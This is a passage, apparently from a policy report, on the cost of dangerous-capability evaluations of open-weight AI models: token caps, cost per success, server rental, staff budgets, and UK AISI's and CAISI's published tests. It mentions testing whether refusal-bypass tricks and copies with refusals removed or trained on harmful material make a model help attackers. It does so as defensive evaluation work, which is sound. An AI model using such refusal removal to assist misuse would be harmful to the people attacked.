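| 20 hours | 30 million | 30 million | |
| 40 hours | 49 million | 60 million | billions |

The estimates fit the illustration for an hour but not the one for a week. They can also be far off for a particular task. According to UK AISI's May post, Mythos Preview solved the six longest cyber tasks on every attempt with 2.5 million tokens, about a fifth of what the table gives for 8 hours. The experts' time estimates may be wrong, or these tasks may suit AI unusually well. UK AISI notes a lot of variation around the trend and has tested it only on cyber and software tasks. The law describes the successful run that uses the fewest tokens, so a cap set exactly at its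 estimate would cut off many attempts that could have succeeded.

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, covers much longer tasks. The agent must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, though it can run the original and read the documentation. Its version must produce exactly the same output on a set of tests, some of them hidden. In the original study, attempts at all but the largest programs could use up to 1 billion tokens. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours to rebuild gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit that Epoch AI thinks would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. Extending the table to that range gives about 80 million to 1 billion tokens, so the cap seems reasonable. With only 10 million tokens, the same model would probably have seemed unable to do the task.

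Even these budgets leave some uncertainty. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the finding that agents rebuilt 17 of the 25 programs perfectly at least once, but never the other eight. Epoch AI has since raised the cap on its public leaderboard to 10 billion tokens, but limits each attempt to seven days. One earlier run lasted 19 days, so this limit would have ended it regardless of the token cap. The models had also probably seen the original programs in training, and unfamiliar programs might take more tokens to rebuild.

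### Recognising an under-budgeted test

Many reports omit the information needed to tell whether the model had enough tokens. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 published sources on the benchmarks they studied. Of these, 69 per cent gave no token limit, more than three quarters gave no time limit, and over half didn't give the number of attempts the model had at each task. A low score from a source that leaves out these details is weak evidence that the model can't do the task.

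Where a report gives more detail, it is most useful to check how the failed attempts ended. An agent that keeps submitting the same wrong answer is unlikely to gain much from more tokens, while one that runs out mid-task might. In the study's condition without feedback, about a third of TerminalBench attempts used up their tokens, compared with 8 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro and none on HealthBench. The limits on time and turns are also worth checking, because they can cause a plateau, and adding tokens would not reveal that cause.

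A reader with the curve can measure how steep it is at the end:

growth at the cap = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) ÷ log₁₀ 2

The growth rate is the number of percentage points that a tenfold larger budget would add if the recent trend continued. A score that rises from 59 to 62 per cent over the last doubling is growing at about 10 points per tenfold increase. McFadyen and colleagues treat anything below 1 point as weak growth. That threshold is very demanding, since it corresponds to a rise of only 0.3 points over the last doubling. With 100 tasks and five attempts at each, two late successes are enough to exceed it. With 20 tasks and three attempts at each, a single late success gives a growth rate of 5.5 points. For a small evaluation, a list of the late successes and the tasks they came from is more informative than the growth rate.

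### Choosing a cap

UK AISI and Irregular suggest choosing the token cap by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Cost per success is high when the cap is so low that almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the cap increases, then rises again as attempts that won't succeed use more tokens. The cap with the lowest cost per success is the most economical, but it may be too low for a dangerous-capability evaluation.

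Suppose an evaluator makes 100 attempts. With a cap of 2 million tokens per attempt, two succeed after 1 million each and the rest use the full allowance, for a total of 99 million tokens per success. With a cap of 10 million, 20 succeed after an average of 4 million each, and the total per success falls to 44 million. With a cap of 50 million, eight more succeed after 30 million each, but the total per success rises to 140 million. An evaluator who chose the cap with the fewest tokens per success would pick 10 million and miss the eight late successes, which may well be the most dangerous.

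Raising the cap until the score stops improving avoids this problem, but METR (2026) points out that the method gives no answer if the score never levels off. In the blog post *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, METR researcher joelbkr suggests that people who care about cost stop the test once the AI has spent more than a human would need for the same task. This limit makes sense for office work but is less suitable for misuse, because an attacker who can't find a willing expert might pay more than the expert would have charged.

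A funder and evaluator could combine these ideas as follows.

1. Estimate how many tokens the attacker described in the contract could afford. Allow for falling prices too, since the weights will remain available. If the price of a token halves every year, the money that buys 50 million tokens today will buy 400 million in three years.
2. Estimate how long the longest task would take a skilled human and use the power law for a first guess. Then add a generous margin. For a 10-hour task the table's method gives 15 to 18 million tokens, and a margin of three makes that roughly 50 million.
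3. Try the strongest available model on a few tasks, including the longest. Use compaction, and set the time and turn limits high enough that the token cap is what ends an attempt.
4. Plot the results and look at how the failures ended. If agents are still solving new tasks near the cap, double it for the unsolved ones, and continue saved attempts where the software allows it. UK AISI is working on a similar check for what it calls "minimum informative budgets".
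5. Stop raising the cap when a doubling brings no new successes, or when it passes the budget estimated in step 1. If the money runs out first, report the score as "at least" the measured figure.
6. Before the main test, fix the cap, the number of attempts and what feedback the agent gets. If a comparison with older results matters, read off the score at the older, lower cap as well.
7. Publish the whole curve, along with the rule for counting tokens and the number of attempts that hit each limit.

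## Estimating the full bill

With the versions, tasks and token cap settled, a funder can work out roughly what an evaluation will cost. Each version of the model has its own token bill:

token bill = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token

full bill = token bills for all versions + grading + hosting + secure test environments + human comparison groups + staff

The terms in the first line multiply, so an evaluator who doubles the tasks, the attempts and the tokens per attempt pays eight times as much. Most of the costs in the second line barely depend on tokens. An expert takes just as long to build a simulated network for a cheap model as for an expensive one.

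Results from single attempts can mislead, so it is risky to save money by cutting the number of attempts per task. *CFAgentBench* (Srivastava, 2026) tested three open-weight models on 40 accounting tasks from the construction industry, with five attempts at each. The best model succeeded on 67 per cent of attempts but succeeded all five times on only 38 per cent of tasks, and the second figure is the one a business cares about. An attacker usually needs to succeed only once, so a dangerous-capability evaluation should also use repeated attempts to count the tasks on which at least one succeeded.

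The average price per token depends on the mix of tokens, because sellers charge most for output, less for new input and least for cached input. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) reports that cached input costs about a tenth as much as ordinary input. Suppose a million tokens cost $5 as output, $1 as new input and 10 cents as cached input. A long run with 90 million cached, 8 million new input and 2 million output tokens costs $27, or 27 cents per million. A short attempt with 1.5 million cached, 0.8 million new input and 0.2 million output tokens costs $1.95, or 78 cents per million. The short attempt's average price is nearly three times as high, even though the seller's list prices are the same.

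### What published evaluations have cost

In April 2026 the EvalEval Coalition, a group that studies AI evaluation, collected the costs of more than a dozen benchmarks in Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. Its main example is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts at benchmark tasks cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. But HAL ran each model on each benchmark only once. The coalition estimates that eight runs, enough for statistically credible results, would cost about $320,000.

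Costs also vary widely around the average. One run of GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, cost between $7.80 and $2,829, depending on the model, the scaffold and the token budget. The coalition also cites Exgentic, a $22,000 study in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold between agent configurations, and attributes this mainly to the choice of scaffold.

A more expensive set-up isn't necessarily better. On a web-browsing benchmark, one agent using Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40 per cent for $1,577, and another using GPT-5 scored 42 per cent for $171. The agents differed in model and scaffold, so the comparison doesn't show which was responsible for the difference. A funder can still protect itself cheaply by asking for a pilot with two or three scaffolds before it agrees to a price.

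Grading is a small cost for some tests and the largest for others. In PaperBench, an agent has to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers, and another model grades the work against 8,316 criteria. The coalition puts one evaluation at about $9,500. Its components are roughly:

- $8,000 for the agent's tokens, at $400 per paper
- $1,320 for grading with a small model, at $66 per paper
- $360 for 240 hours on a modest chip, at $1.50 an hour

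These add up to $9,680, close to the published total. If the evaluator used OpenAI's larger o1 model as the judge, grading would cost about $16,600, twice as much as the agent's tokens. Eight runs would cost more than $75,000 even with the cheaper judge. Many cyber tasks avoid the cost of a judge because a short program can check whether the agent found the hidden text.

Tests of whether AI can do AI research often require paying for chips as well as tokens, because the agent has to train models. MLE-bench gives an agent 75 data-science competitions and 24 hours on one chip for each. A single pass takes 1,800 chip-hours, which the coalition prices at $2,700. Tokens bring the total to about $5,500.

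Many of these prices are dated. PaperBench's $400 per paper is for an agent using o1, and the most expensive GAIA run used o3, both now old models. The coalition's price of $2.50 an hour for renting an Nvidia H100 chip is now too low; the rent was $2.95 on 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The price also depends on how the customer rents. In mid-October an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A funder should therefore get new quotes, though the coalition's figures are still useful for seeing which choices affect the bill most.

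### UK AISI's comparison of open and closed models

UK AISI's July 2026 study of cyber capability has more recent prices and tested open-weight models directly. It compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, each a candidate for the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity when it was released, with earlier closed models.

The first part of the study used 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Of these, 18 needed a technical background but little security experience, 25 suited someone with one to three years in the field, 19 needed three to ten years and 8 needed more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. The second part used cyber ranges, mainly a 32-step attack called The Last Ones. Each model generally had 10 runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

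| Open-weight model | Narrow tasks | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released 4 months earlier | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

UK AISI concluded from these results that leading open-weight models trail the closed frontier by 4 to 7 months. Its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025 had found a gap of 6 to 10 months. V4-Pro's lag on The Last Ones must be longer than the new range, because Sonnet 4.5 was itself behind the frontier when it came out.

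The result on narrow tasks probably isn't due to a low token cap, which can make weaker models look closer to the frontier than they are. UK AISI repeated the comparison on its full suite of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per attempt, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed ones. The evidence from the ranges is weaker because there are fewer ranges than tasks. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, and UK AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. The ranges also have no active defenders.

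The figure of 4 to 7 months has two other limits. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps UK AISI had ever measured, and the study gives no reason to assume that open-weight models will match those jumps on the same schedule.

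UK AISI found much larger differences in price than in capability. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro.

These are the developers' list prices. UK AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosting companies, so its costs may have differed. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, a September 2026 paper from Ornn, a company that tracks computing prices, cites listings in which 18 to 22 hosts offered the same popular open models. The most expensive host charged 1.8 to 5.6 times as much for output as the cheapest. Cheaper hosts may also compress the model or be less reliable, so an evaluator would have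 to check for both.

### Working out the token bill

UK AISI's prices for a range run come to 85 cents per million tokens for Opus 4.6, 46 cents for GLM-5.2 and just over 1 cent for V4-Pro. The table applies these rates to four tests.

| Test | Total tokens | Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.2 | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 narrow tasks × 5 attempts × 2.5 million tokens | 875 million | $740 | $400 | $10 |
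| The same with 50 million tokens per attempt | 17.5 billion | $14,900 | $8,050 | $210 |
| 10 runs on one cyber range × 100 million tokens | 1 billion | $850 | $460 | $12 |
| 100 week-long tasks × 5 attempts × 1 billion tokens | 500 billion | $425,000 | $230,000 | $6,000 |

The table overstates the bill because it assumes that every attempt uses its whole cap. SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of 20 large software projects, gives agents budgets of up to a billion tokens. Attempts used 31 million on average and 877 million at most, according to ZenML (2026), which keeps a database of AI projects. If the week-long tasks also averaged 31 million, the bottom row would fall to about $7,100 for GLM-5.2 and $185 for V4-Pro. But the best agent solved only 26 per cent of the SWE-Marathon projects, and a stronger one might work productively for longer and use more tokens.

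Actual bills for long tasks vary just as much. Epoch AI paid $251 for the 14-hour run in which Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, and $2,600 for a 19-day run on one of its largest programs. Five hundred attempts would cost about $125,000 at the first price and $1.3 million at the second. A funder planning a test of this length should run a few tasks first and budget from what they cost.

The table also assumes that the average token price from a cyber range applies to other tasks, which probably makes the estimated bill for narrow tasks too low. At 46 cents per million tokens, five attempts of up to 2.5 million tokens each would cost at most $5.75 per task for GLM-5.2. Yet UK AISI reported $6.12 per task, on tasks that the model solved every time and presumably without needing its full token allowance. For V4-Pro, the calculated maximum is 15 cents and the reported cost is 28 cents. The reported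 costs for both Opus models also exceeded their calculated maximums.

The most likely explanation is that long range runs contain more cached input, which lowers their average price. The reported costs might also come from the runs with a cap of 50 million tokens. UK AISI doesn't specify which runs it used, or whether the cost per task covers one attempt or all five. Seventy such tasks would cost about $430 with GLM-5.2 and $20 with V4-Pro if it covers all five, or about $2,100 and $100 if it covers one. The $400 and $10 in the table are therefore not safe upper limits, although even the higher estimates are small compared with the other costs of an evaluation.

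### Renting servers for modified versions

Hosting companies sell access to popular models as released, so an evaluator who has removed a model's safeguards, or trained it further on harmful material, will usually have to run that version on rented servers. The same applies when the prompts or answers are too sensitive to send through another company's service.

The size of the model determines the minimum number of chips. At 8 bits per parameter, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters takes up 1,600 gigabytes. A server with eight 80-gigabyte H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, so running the model takes at least three servers, which leaves 320 gigabytes for the text being processed. The table gives the rent for a 30-day month at the coalition's price and at the late-November price.

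| Precision | Size of weights | Servers needed | Rent at $2.50 per chip-hour | Rent at $2.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 3,200 GB | 6 | $86,000 | $102,000 |
| 8 bits | 1,600 GB | 3 | $43,000 | $51,000 |
| 4 bits | 800 GB | 2 | $29,000 | $34,000 |

At 16 bits, the weights would completely fill five servers, leaving no memory for anything else. These costs are for running the model. Training it further takes more memory, so making the modified copies could require extra servers for a few days.

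Suppose the evaluator tests three modified versions at 8 bits, each with 70 tasks, five attempts per task and 50 million tokens per attempt, for a total of 52.5 billion tokens. A hosting company would charge about $24,000 at GLM-5.2's price and about $625 at V4-Pro's, compared with $51,000 for a month of rented servers. To finish within the month, the 24 chips together would have to process about 20,000 tokens a second. That seems feasible if most of the tokens are cached input, but it would be wise to measure the speed before signing a lease.

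Hosting companies can charge less because they spread each server's rent over many customers. Ornn calculates that running OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on H100s costs 27 cents per million output tokens if the chips run at full capacity, but 64 cents in its more realistic base case. An evaluator can keep its chips fairly busy by running many attempts at once, though agents spend some time waiting for their tools. Ornn worked from published speeds for much smaller models than the one in this example and counted only output tokens, so its prices aren't comparable with UK AISI's.

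Delays also add to the bill. Three servers cost about $1,700 a day whether or not they are doing useful work, so a week spent fixing software wastes about $12,000. Evaluators can avoid much of this by debugging the whole set-up with a small model on a single chip. Newer chips don't necessarily reduce the bill. EconoTimes' November figures put the H200 at $6.88 an hour and the B200 at $9.52, so these chips save money only if their extra memory and speed make up for more than twice the rent.

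### Paying for people

The coalition's totals cover tokens, chips and automated grading, but not wages. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) describe some of the work behind an evaluation in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*. They maintained a public collection of more than 70 evaluations. Volunteers added to it by rewriting published tests to run on common software, working in five-week cohorts with one project manager for every five to ten engineers. To check a new version, they often ran it on only part of the data, spending at most $100 or covering 10 to 20 per cent of the questions.

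If an engineer costs $200,000 a year including overheads, five weeks of full-time work costs about $19,000, nearly 200 times the $100 limit on computing. The volunteers may have worked part-time, which would make the real ratio smaller. But they were adapting tests that others had designed, and new tests take more work. Many new tests also never reach the stage where an agent can attempt them. Srivastava wrote 1,014 task specifications, but the main set that agents can run has only 40.

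Human comparison groups show how long a task takes a skilled person and whether the instructions are clear. RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research skills, gives people and agents up to eight hours on each of seven problems. The coalition estimates that the chips for one pass by an agent cost $140 to $840. The human results come from 71 attempts by experts, totaling up to 568 hours, which would cost up to about $85,000 at an assumed $150 an hour.

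Longer tasks raise the cost. Paying one expert per task to attempt 100 week-long tasks would cost $600,000 at the same hourly rate, and paying three per task would cost $1.8 million. Evaluators can save most of this money by estimating how long the tasks would take people, as UK AISI did for The Last Ones, but this makes the comparison with people less reliable.

Laboratory trials, which test whether an AI model helps people carry out real biology procedures, are likely to be among the most expensive items. Paying sixty novices $40 an hour for 100 hours each would cost $240,000. Laboratory space, materials, safety supervision and ethical review would add to that. Since these trials measure what people can do with the model's help, a fall in token prices would hardly reduce their cost.

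Most of the cost of secure environments is also staff time. Each attempt needs a fresh copy of the test network, cut off from the internet. Ten simultaneous runs on The Last Ones would need about 200 simulated machines. At an assumed 10 cents an hour each, two days of use would cost only $960, but someone still has to build the network, reset it and make sure an agent can't get out.

The example budget below for a first cyber evaluation assumes a 1.6-trillion-parameter open-weight model at GLM-5.2's token price, with Opus 4.6 as the closed comparison. Staff cost $200,000 a year and outside experts cost $150 an hour.

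| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Released version, hosted | 70 tasks × 5 attempts × 50 million tokens | $8,000 |
| Closed comparison model | The same number of tokens | $15,000 |
| Cyber range, both models | 10 runs × 100 million tokens each | $1,300 |
| Three modified versions, self-hosted | 24 H100s for a month at $2.95 an hour | $51,000 |
| Running the tests and analysing the results | 3 people for 3 months | $150,000 |
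| Building a new cyber range | 2 specialists for 3 months | $100,000 |
| Human comparison group | 10 experts × 20 hours | $30,000 |
| **Total** | | **about $355,000** |

Labor accounts for almost four fifths of this bill. Computing costs about $75,000, mostly for servers that run the modified versions. An evaluator with free computing would still need $280,000.

Testing the next model takes less work because the range already exists, the experts have already attempted it, and the results for the closed comparison model remain usable for a while. If the same three people need only one month, staff would cost $50,000 and computing about $60,000. Staff are therefore the larger expense when an organisation creates a test, but computing can cost more when the organisation reuses that test on one model after another. Week-long tasks could add several hundred thousand dollars in tokens, and measuring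 how long people take to complete them would probably cost at least as much.

These estimates depend on the assumed wages and working time. Doubling the time needed to build the range would add $100,000, more than the whole computing budget. A funder comparing bids should therefore examine the staffing plan at least as closely as the token estimate.

### Why bills rise while tokens get cheaper

In his May 2025 talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier of Epoch AI thought a thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities might cost millions of dollars a year, because reasoning models do better the more one spends on running them. But he also said the price of reaching any given level of performance was falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

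That range is too wide for budgeting. Gundlach and colleagues narrowed it by calculating the price of running whole benchmarks from April 2024 to November 2025, using the cheapest seller of each model. They fitted a regression of this form:

log(price of running the benchmark) = a + b × performance + c × time

Performance here is the score, transformed to stretch out differences near 0 and 100 per cent. The price changes at rate c when performance is fixed. The table shows their results for models that offered the best score for the price at release.

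| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price for the same score | 90% confidence interval | Open-weight models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6-fold |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | Too few models |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a fall of 5 to 10 times a year. They suggest that their estimates are lower than Cottier's partly because they count the extra tokens that newer models use. The software result is very uncertain because its interval includes 1, which would mean no fall at all. Software is also the closest of the three to the agent tasks in a cyber evaluation, so a funder shouldn't rely on a tenfold fall for those tasks.

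The price of running the best model rose about 3 to 18 times a year over the same period. Bills rose even though tokens got cheaper, because the best models use so many more tokens. If the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, the bill for that score is ten times higher. Across all the models in the data, the cost of running a benchmark stayed level or rose.

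The test of GLM-5.2 cost $8,050. If prices fall 5- to 10-fold over the next year, reaching the same score will then cost roughly $800 to $1,600. If the cost of testing the best model grows as it did in Gundlach and colleagues' data, a comparable test of next year's best model will cost $24,000 to $145,000. The upper figure depends on the fastest growth they found also applying to cyber tasks, which nobody has shown. Staff costs would not follow either trend.

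Cheaper chips may contribute less to falling prices than they used to. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold yearly fall in prices to better algorithms and assume that the same hardware performance gets about 30 per cent cheaper each year. But chip rents have recently risen. Ornn found that the spot price of the older A100 rose 20 per cent between March and September 2026, even as more A100s came onto the market. Newer chips may still do more work per dollar, but an evaluator who rents the same servers as last year can't count on paying less.

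A funder could save a lot of money by waiting a year to test a model, but Cottier argues that the delay makes the results less useful. By then, many more people can afford to use the same capability, and if the model is open-weight, they will also have had the weights for a year. Epoch AI reported a price of $1,000 for turning a Firefox fix into an exploit with GLM 5.3. If that price fell as fast as benchmark prices did, it would be $100 to $200 after a year.

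## Public budgets: what government institutes spend and test

The example cyber evaluation costs about $355,000 the first time and about $110,000 for each later model. Governments already pay for tests of this kind, though their budgets differ widely. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November. That implies roughly $80 million for UK AISI, which has given its own funding as £66 million a year, a similar sum in dollars.

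| Body | Money | Open-weight models in its published tests | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million a year | Several DeepSeek models, Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 | None; developers cooperate voluntarily |
| UK AISI | About $80 million a year | DeepSeek V4-Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 | None; developers cooperate voluntarily |
| European Commission's AI Office | About €9 million for outside evaluators, offered in 2025 | Relies mainly on developers' own tests | Can demand information, test models, restrict sales and impose fines |

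UK AISI reports more than 100 technical staff. CAISI must be much smaller, because $10 million would employ only 50 people at the $200,000 per person assumed in the example budget, with nothing left for computing.

For open-weight models, the lack of legal power matters mainly before release, when an institute can't yet download the weights.

### What CAISI has tested

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and has since reported on most of the leading Chinese releases.

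| Model | Released | CAISI's report | Where CAISI placed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | Below GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on software and cyber tasks for agents |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | May 2026 | About eight months behind the frontier, on nine benchmarks |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | Overall like GPT-5.2, six months older; in cyber like Claude Opus 4.6, four months older |
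| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026, weights about two weeks later | 17 September 2026 | The most cyber-capable open-weight model |

Most of these reports came out about a month after the model did, when anyone could already download the weights. The exception is a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, which UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published jointly on 23 July, a week after the model's launch and four days before its developer's planned deadline for releasing the weights. Governments can evidently work fast enough to publish a preliminary assessment before the weights are released, if the developer leaves a gap after launch.

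CAISI seems to choose models to evaluate more for their capability than their popularity. It called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but a month later the model had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss. Choosing by capability makes sense if the worry is misuse, since an attacker needs only one copy, but it makes less sense if the worry is ordinary users relying on a faulty model.

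The same report shows how much a ranking can depend on the test. Kimi K2 Thinking beat gpt-oss by 50.5 per cent to 42.2 on CVE-Bench, which tests the exploitation of known software flaws, but lost by 49.5 to 40.0 on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges. A funder who paid for only one of these tests would have misjudged how firmly either model led in cybersecurity.

### Inside the GLM-5.2 evaluation

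CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how a small institute spends its money. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on rented cloud servers with Nvidia's H200, B200 and B300 chips. It did not use Z.ai's own service or another company's hosted version, so it knew how the model was set up. It ran a version compressed to 8 bits because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its users. To check the set-up, it first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores.

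For the mathematics tests, CAISI used Z.ai's recommended prompt wording. Scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it.

The table shows some of the results, along with those of Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger closed model. For the capability tests, CAISI ran the closed models with their external filters switched off.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Mythos Preview | Gap between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview, in points |
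|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 21.4% | not tested | 57.2% | 276 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking challenges) | 39.3% | 32% (estimated) | 65.6% | 188 |
| PortBench (translating programs) | 41.7% | 43.8% | 80.1% | 300 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 75.3% | 73.6% | 89.6% | 180 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 91.4% | 90.4% | 92.9% | 36 |

The last column is a rough conversion to the scale that CAISI uses to combine benchmarks. Its method comes from educational testing, where examiners estimate the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question at the same time:

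chance that model i solves task j = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability of i − difficulty of j))

CAISI then rescales ability so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger solves it about 91 per cent of the time. CAISI fitted the overall scale to 35 models and 15 benchmarks. It estimated that GLM-5.2 was six months behind by looking for the frontier model closest to it on that scale.

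This method is weak because it assumes a single ability. In the table, the distance between the same two models ranges from 36 to 300 points, though the exact numbers are only rough because the conversion treats an average score as a chance of success. A suite with more science questions would probably shorten the apparent lag, and one with more long agent tasks would lengthen it. The eight-month figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro has the same weakness, and UK AISI's estimates of that model's lag also differed between narrow tasks and the institute's cyber range.

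The token caps are another weakness. CAISI allowed 1 million "weighted" tokens on PortBench and the hacking challenges, and half that on SWE-Bench Verified. It counts an output token as one, adds 0.23 for each new input token, and adds another 0.02 for every input token, including repeated ones. Take the long run in the previous section's price example, with 90 million cached, 8 million new input and 2 million output tokens:

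2 + (0.23 × 8) + (0.02 × 98) = 5.8 million weighted tokens

CAISI's cap is equivalent to about 17 million ordinary tokens at that mix, but only about 6 million at the mix from the short attempt. UK AISI allows 50 million on its hardest narrow tasks, so CAISI's hacking scores may well be too low for all the models. CAISI notes that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably in part because of the token budget.

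The weights roughly follow what sellers charge, so the cap also limits spending. At $5 per million output tokens, an attempt on PortBench costs at most about $5, and one pass through all 489 SWE-Bench Verified problems costs at most about $1,200. If eight H200s were enough, renting them for the 22 days between the model's release and the date on the report would cost about $29,000 at late-November prices. Like the example budget, these figures suggest staff were the larger expense.

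The main advantage of CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 over the developer's own tests was its private benchmarks. Z.ai, the developer, described the model as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding. On a software benchmark that CAISI wrote and never published, it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Because the tasks were unpublished, Z.ai's training data could not have included them, but outsiders also can't check them.

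CAISI also tested safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, and well-known tricks for getting around refusals often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused during ten exploit-building tasks with no stated malicious purpose. In biology, it answered more sensitive questions than the American models did. The biology test measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct.

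CAISI tested three of the five versions that a full evaluation should consider: the model as released, in compressed form and with tools. It did not test a copy with the trained refusals removed or one with further training on harmful material. CAISI acknowledges that its safeguard results are therefore only a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The missing tests probably make little difference for exploit-building, where there were no refusals to remove, but they could make a large difference for biology.

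### What CAISI stopped publishing

In April the administration hired the AI researcher Collin Burns as director of CAISI and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since acted as director.

In June, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out a new executive order on AI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the story. On 30 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House in a letter to let CAISI publish its research (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

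But CAISI kept publishing evaluations. The GLM-5.2 assessment appeared on 17 July (NIST, 2026), and the joint Kimi K3 report six days later. In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna asked the Commerce Secretary why CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna, 2026). The Kimi K2 Thinking evaluation had measured how often the model repeated Chinese Communist Party talking points (about 26 per cent of them in Chinese and 7 per cent in English), but the GLM-5.2 assessment has no such section.

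The GLM-5.3 assessment followed in September. NIST's list of the centre's publications includes that assessment and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. The Associated Press's report in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad.

The pause probably applied mainly to reviews of American models. All the models that CAISI has assessed by name on that list since June are Chinese. American models appear in those reports only as comparisons, though these are informative. The GLM-5.2 assessment, for example, includes cyber scores for three closed American models without their filters. The public has therefore lost less information about open-weight models than the headlines suggest.

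A lack of money does not explain whatever CAISI withheld, because publishing a finished evaluation costs almost nothing and extra funding would not have restored the censorship results. A lack of independence may be the more lasting problem. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others think it might bring the centre more prominence and money.

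### The American framework and its exemption for open models

The reported pause stems from Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes how the order works. National security agencies build a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities. If a model passes the classified threshold, the government asks its developer for access for up to 30 days before the first release to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and the Federation objects that no outsider with the relevant expertise could catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, check the assessments.

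The administration finished the details of its AI testing framework in early August but did not publish them. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, cite three people familiar with the policy, who said it would focus on top closed models from American developers and leave out open-weight ones. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, describes the exemption as covering open-weight models made by American companies. Chinese developers don't submit their models to the framework anyway. The text was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The administration later refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing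 Framework* reports. Outsiders therefore can't check the exemption's wording, or whether it has changed since August, when the administration reportedly planned to include open models once they reached the frontier.

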